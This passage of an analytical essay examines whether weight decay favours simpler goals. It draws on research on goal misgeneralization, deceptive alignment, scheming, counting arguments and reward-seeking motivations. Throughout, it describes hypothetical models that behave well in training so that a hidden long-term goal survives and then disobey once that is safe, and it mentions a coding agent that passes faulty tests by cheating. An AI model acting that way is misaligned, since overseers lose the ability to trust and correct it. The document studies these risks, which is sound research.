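Langosco and colleagues list no weight decay among their training settings, so their results don't show how it affects goals. There may be no published experiment that varies only weight decay and measures which goal an agent learns. Later work on goal misgeneralization has changed other parts of training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, replaces the usual objective of maximizing average reward with minimizing worst-case expected regret, where regret is how far an agent falls short of the best achievable reward. The paper proves that an agent that approximately maximizes average reward can still misgeneralize, but one that approximately minimizes worst-case expected regret can't. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find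 the optimal behavior.

Average reward gives little weight to rare situations, and weight decay could make this problem worse. Suppose that a substitute goal fails on a fraction p of training levels, that each failure adds c to the loss, and that the substitute saves Δ in squared norm. The penalized loss then favors the substitute if

pc < (λ/2)Δ

With p = 0.02, c = 1 and λ = 0.01, the substitute would have to save more than 4. This is a rough guide, because the losses used in reinforcement learning don't measure missed reward directly. An agent could also run right and memorize the exceptions, but 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 exceptions. Memorizing them would probably require a larger norm than learning to recognize a coin. That might explain why so few random coins were enough, but Langosco and colleagues did not measure norms.

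The closest evidence on decay comes from Li and colleagues' parentheses classifiers, where the rule that decay favored depended on the number of layers. About a quarter of their transformers followed the counting rule perfectly, but none of their LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, learned it. These networks only label strings, so the results may not carry over to agents that plan and act.

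### What a goal costs in norm

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) note in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that discussions of simplicity usually consider a goal in isolation, not the whole configuration of weights involved in pursuing it. Weight decay penalizes the whole configuration, so the relevant quantity for each goal is the smallest squared norm of any network that fits the training data and pursues that goal. Any part that the network needs regardless of its goal adds the same amount to each squared norm, so it does not affect the comparison.

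Suppose, for example, that detecting an object takes a squared norm of 2 and connecting a detector to the agent's actions takes a squared norm of 1.

| Goal | What the network must add | Added squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Run right | A constant preference for rightward moves | 1 |
| Reach the end wall | A connection from a wall detector that it already uses for jumping | 1 |
| Get the coin | A coin detector and a connection | 3 |
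| Get the coin, when another task already requires detecting coins | A connection | 1 |

A goal of reaching the coin adds a lot to the weight norm only if the network has no other use for recognizing coins. A connection also needs less weight when the internal signal it carries is stronger, as with shortcut features.

Exceptions increase the weight norm if the network has to store them separately, as it stored individual sums in modular addition. An exception based on a distinction the network already makes, such as between day and night, may need only one more connection.

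How much planning adds to the norm depends on the architecture. A network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly can plan further ahead without additional weights, while a network with a fixed stack of layers needs new weights for each further step. If the weights for one step have a squared norm of 2, the weights for five steps have a squared norm of 2 in the repeating network and 10 in the stack. But if other tasks already require five steps of planning, planning five steps ahead for this goal adds nothing to the norm.

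A large general-purpose model probably already has most of this machinery. Versions of it with different goals may then differ only in the few weights that direct its knowledge and planning toward a particular outcome.

### Code length, parameter count and norm

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that these few weights could favor deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of another goal. Hubinger assumes training so thorough that every successful model fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model then behave identically in training. The first has the developers' goal as its own. The second tries to find out what the developers want and do it. The third, the deceptive model, has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever, and behaves well so that training will not change it.

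Hubinger assumes that all three models have the same world knowledge and planning procedure, so they differ in complexity only through their goals. The model that shares the developers' goal has to specify all of it, and the model that looks for that goal has to specify a reliable way to find it. The deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. If the developers' goal is complex enough, a preference for simplicity would therefore favor the deceptive model. That model needs extra reasoning to work out that good behavior serves its goal, but Hubinger counts this as computing time, not complexity, and expects developers to select for simplicity more than for speed.

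Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm. Weight decay doesn't penalize this length directly. Musat's theorem connects minimum norm to program length for looped networks, but it is too imprecise to rank goals whose programs differ only slightly in length. In a network with a fixed stack of layers, the deceptive model's extra reasoning may need its own weights, so weight decay could penalize reasoning that Hubinger counts only as computing time.

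*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the length of an algorithm's code from the number of parameters a network uses to implement it, and mostly relies on the parameter count. It also points out that the reasoning of a schemer, a model that behaves well in training as a way to gain power, could take additional parameters. Parameter count is closer than code length to what weight decay penalizes, but it can still rank solutions in the opposite order from weight decay. Suppose four units carry the same signal and the output must reproduce that signal at full strength. One connection of weight 1 has a squared norm of 1, while four connections of weight 0.25 produce the same output with a squared norm of 0.25. Weight decay therefore favors the four connections, although they use more parameters.

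### How much a simpler goal could save

Carlsmith estimates that the saving would be very small. If a model with a trillion parameters spends at most 1% of them on 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. Leaving out one such concept would save only a millionth of the model's parameters. But a deceptive model can't leave out such a concept, because behaving well requires a concept of what its developers want. The saving comes only from directing the model at one concept it already has instead of another. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, an average-length label would take at most 50 more parameters than the simplest one.

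In the idealized theory, even a small saving can decide a tie, but the smaller it is, the longer the selection can take. Suppose two tied solutions lie a distance d apart along the zero-loss set, and their squared norms differ by Δ. Under the slow flow of Boursier and colleagues, moving from the larger norm to the smaller one takes at least

2d²/Δ

decay periods. With d = 1 and Δ = 0.01, that is 200 decay periods, far more than any of the language-model runs in earlier sections lasted. In practice, noise, the optimizer or a slight difference in training loss could easily outweigh such a weak pull. If the norm first has to rise along the way, the slow flow never makes the move at all.

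Carlsmith also finds one prediction of this argument implausible. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, regardless of the path it took, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the simplest long-term goal, perhaps maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen played no part in training. Concepts that are prominent in training may be easier to turn into goals, but this would also favor the developers' goal, which is especially prominent.

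### Counting possible goals

Another argument for expecting deceptive alignment is based on counting goals. Almost any long-term goal gives a model that understands its training a reason to behave well, but only a few goals are ones developers want. There are therefore more possible deceptive models than aligned ones, so training should be more likely to find a deceptive one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning implies that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit additions. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers on the rest, yet trained networks generalize. Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but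 fail on test data, and found such networks close to the good solutions that ordinary training reaches.

The objection clearly applies to weight decay, which ranks solutions by norm, not by how common they are. If a million goals each need a squared norm of 10 and one goal needs 9, the minimum-norm solution pursues that one. The number of goals of a kind matters only indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to include one that needs an unusually small norm. Hubinger and Carlsmith use this version of the argument when they compare the simplest goals of each kind.

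Some replies to Belrose and Pope's essay defended counting by applying it to programs or parameter settings instead of functions. More parameter settings implement simple functions than complex ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. But this measures how much of the parameter space a goal occupies, and ranking goals this way can give a different order than ranking them by the smallest norm needed to implement them. The definition of a counting argument in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) requires that we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Weight decay can provide such a reason where it is effective, but it can also favor an unwanted goal.

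Belrose and Pope also reject the simplicity argument because the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks overfit, since giving a constant answer on all inputs outside the training set is simpler than generalizing. A norm penalty doesn't favor this kind of overfitting, because the network would also need some way to tell which inputs were outside the training set. A deceptive model also has to distinguish training from real opportunities, but it could do so with general knowledge that it needs for other tasks.

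Belrose and Pope add that networks are biased toward functions that change gradually, while a deceptive model must change its behavior abruptly in response to subtle cues. In a two-layer ReLU network with one input, abrupt changes do require a larger norm. Raising the output from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.1 incurs a penalty of 20 if the biases are not penalized, and over a width of 0.01 the penalty is 200. But a large model may turn a subtle cue into a clear internal signal for other reasons, and acting on that signal would then take little additional norm.

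### Weights that training never uses

Hubinger notes that once a deceptive model behaves as well as possible, the content of its goal no longer affects the training loss, so only "regularization updates" can still change that goal. Weight decay is one source of such updates and would affect different parts of the model differently.

Some weights might operate only in situations that never occur in training, such as those in a circuit that makes the model disobey its developers once it can do so safely. The loss gives these weights no gradient, so weight decay steadily shrinks them. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest a similar process. If a deceptive model never has to do anything in training except earn reward, its other tendencies may weaken until it only seeks reward. This prediction follows more directly from how weight decay works than any of the simplicity arguments do, and it counts against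 deceptive alignment.

The prediction fails if disobedience needs no weights of its own. A model might use its general knowledge and planning to work out that it can now safely disobey, and it also uses those abilities in training, so the loss preserves them. The loss also keeps weight decay from erasing the model's goal, because the goal motivates its good behavior. Weight decay could still replace the goal with one that motivates the same behavior with a smaller weight norm. Carlsmith observes that a model that foresaw this replacement would have less reason to behave well in training, since good behavior would not protect its goal.

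In any case, fine-tuning is usually far too short for weight decay to remove unused weights.

### One general motivation or many habits

Mallen and Shlegeris consider more possibilities than deceptive and aligned models. They describe three kinds of motivation that reinforcement learning could favor equally: seeking reward or something closely tied to it, seeking a long-term goal that requires getting through training, and a mixture of narrower motivations that together earn the most reward. Because all three can produce the same behavior in training, other influences must determine which one a model learns. They suggest that a general motivation may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones, while narrow ones are faster to compute.

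The choice between one general motivation and many narrow ones resembles the choice between a general circuit and a list of memorized sums. The general motivation needs a smaller norm than the narrow ones combined once training covers enough different kinds of situation. Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers may use only a handful of ways to compute reward, so a few narrow motivations could be enough. If other tasks already require planning, the general motivation could have the smaller norm with far fewer kinds of situation.

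A model with the goal its developers intended may not be among the zero-loss solutions. If the reward is flawed, for example because a coding agent can pass faulty tests by cheating, a model that does what its developers want earns less reward than one that exploits the flaw. The loss then favors other motivations directly, whatever the norm of the weights that produce them.

A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the original account leaves out how a model's own reflection shapes its motivations, which may be the main influence. It also predicts that motivations will change during deployment as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other. Weight decay acts only during training, so it doesn't directly control changes that arise in a model's reasoning or stored notes.

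### More uniform, simpler or closer to what developers intend

The best-supported claim is that weight decay makes the outcome more uniform across training runs. This happened in linear models and in the one-layer networks of Li and colleagues, but less reliably in deeper networks. One could test whether it also applies to goals by retraining the agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek with different seeds at several strengths of decay and checking whether their color preferences converge.

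Whether weight decay leads to simpler goals depends on the measure of simplicity. If training runs long enough, weight decay favors goals that a given network can implement with a small weight norm. Those goals need not have a short description in words or code, and the favored goal can change with the number of layers.

The theory doesn't imply that weight decay brings goals closer to what developers intend. If the developers of the CoinRun agent had wanted it to run right, the same network with the same norm would have been a success. Preferring simple rules works for modular addition because the addition table follows a simple rule. Carlsmith points out that this justification doesn't carry over easily to goals, since there is usually no true goal for training to discover. Developers could try to reduce the extra norm that the intended goal requires, for instance by adding tasks that require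 the agent to recognize coins, but this would help only if it didn't reduce the extra norm for unwanted goals by the same amount.

Greater uniformity can hide a mistake. If agents trained with different seeds pursue different goals in a new situation, developers can see that the training data did not determine the goal. But they cannot detect the problem by comparing agents if weight decay leads every agent to the same wrong goal.
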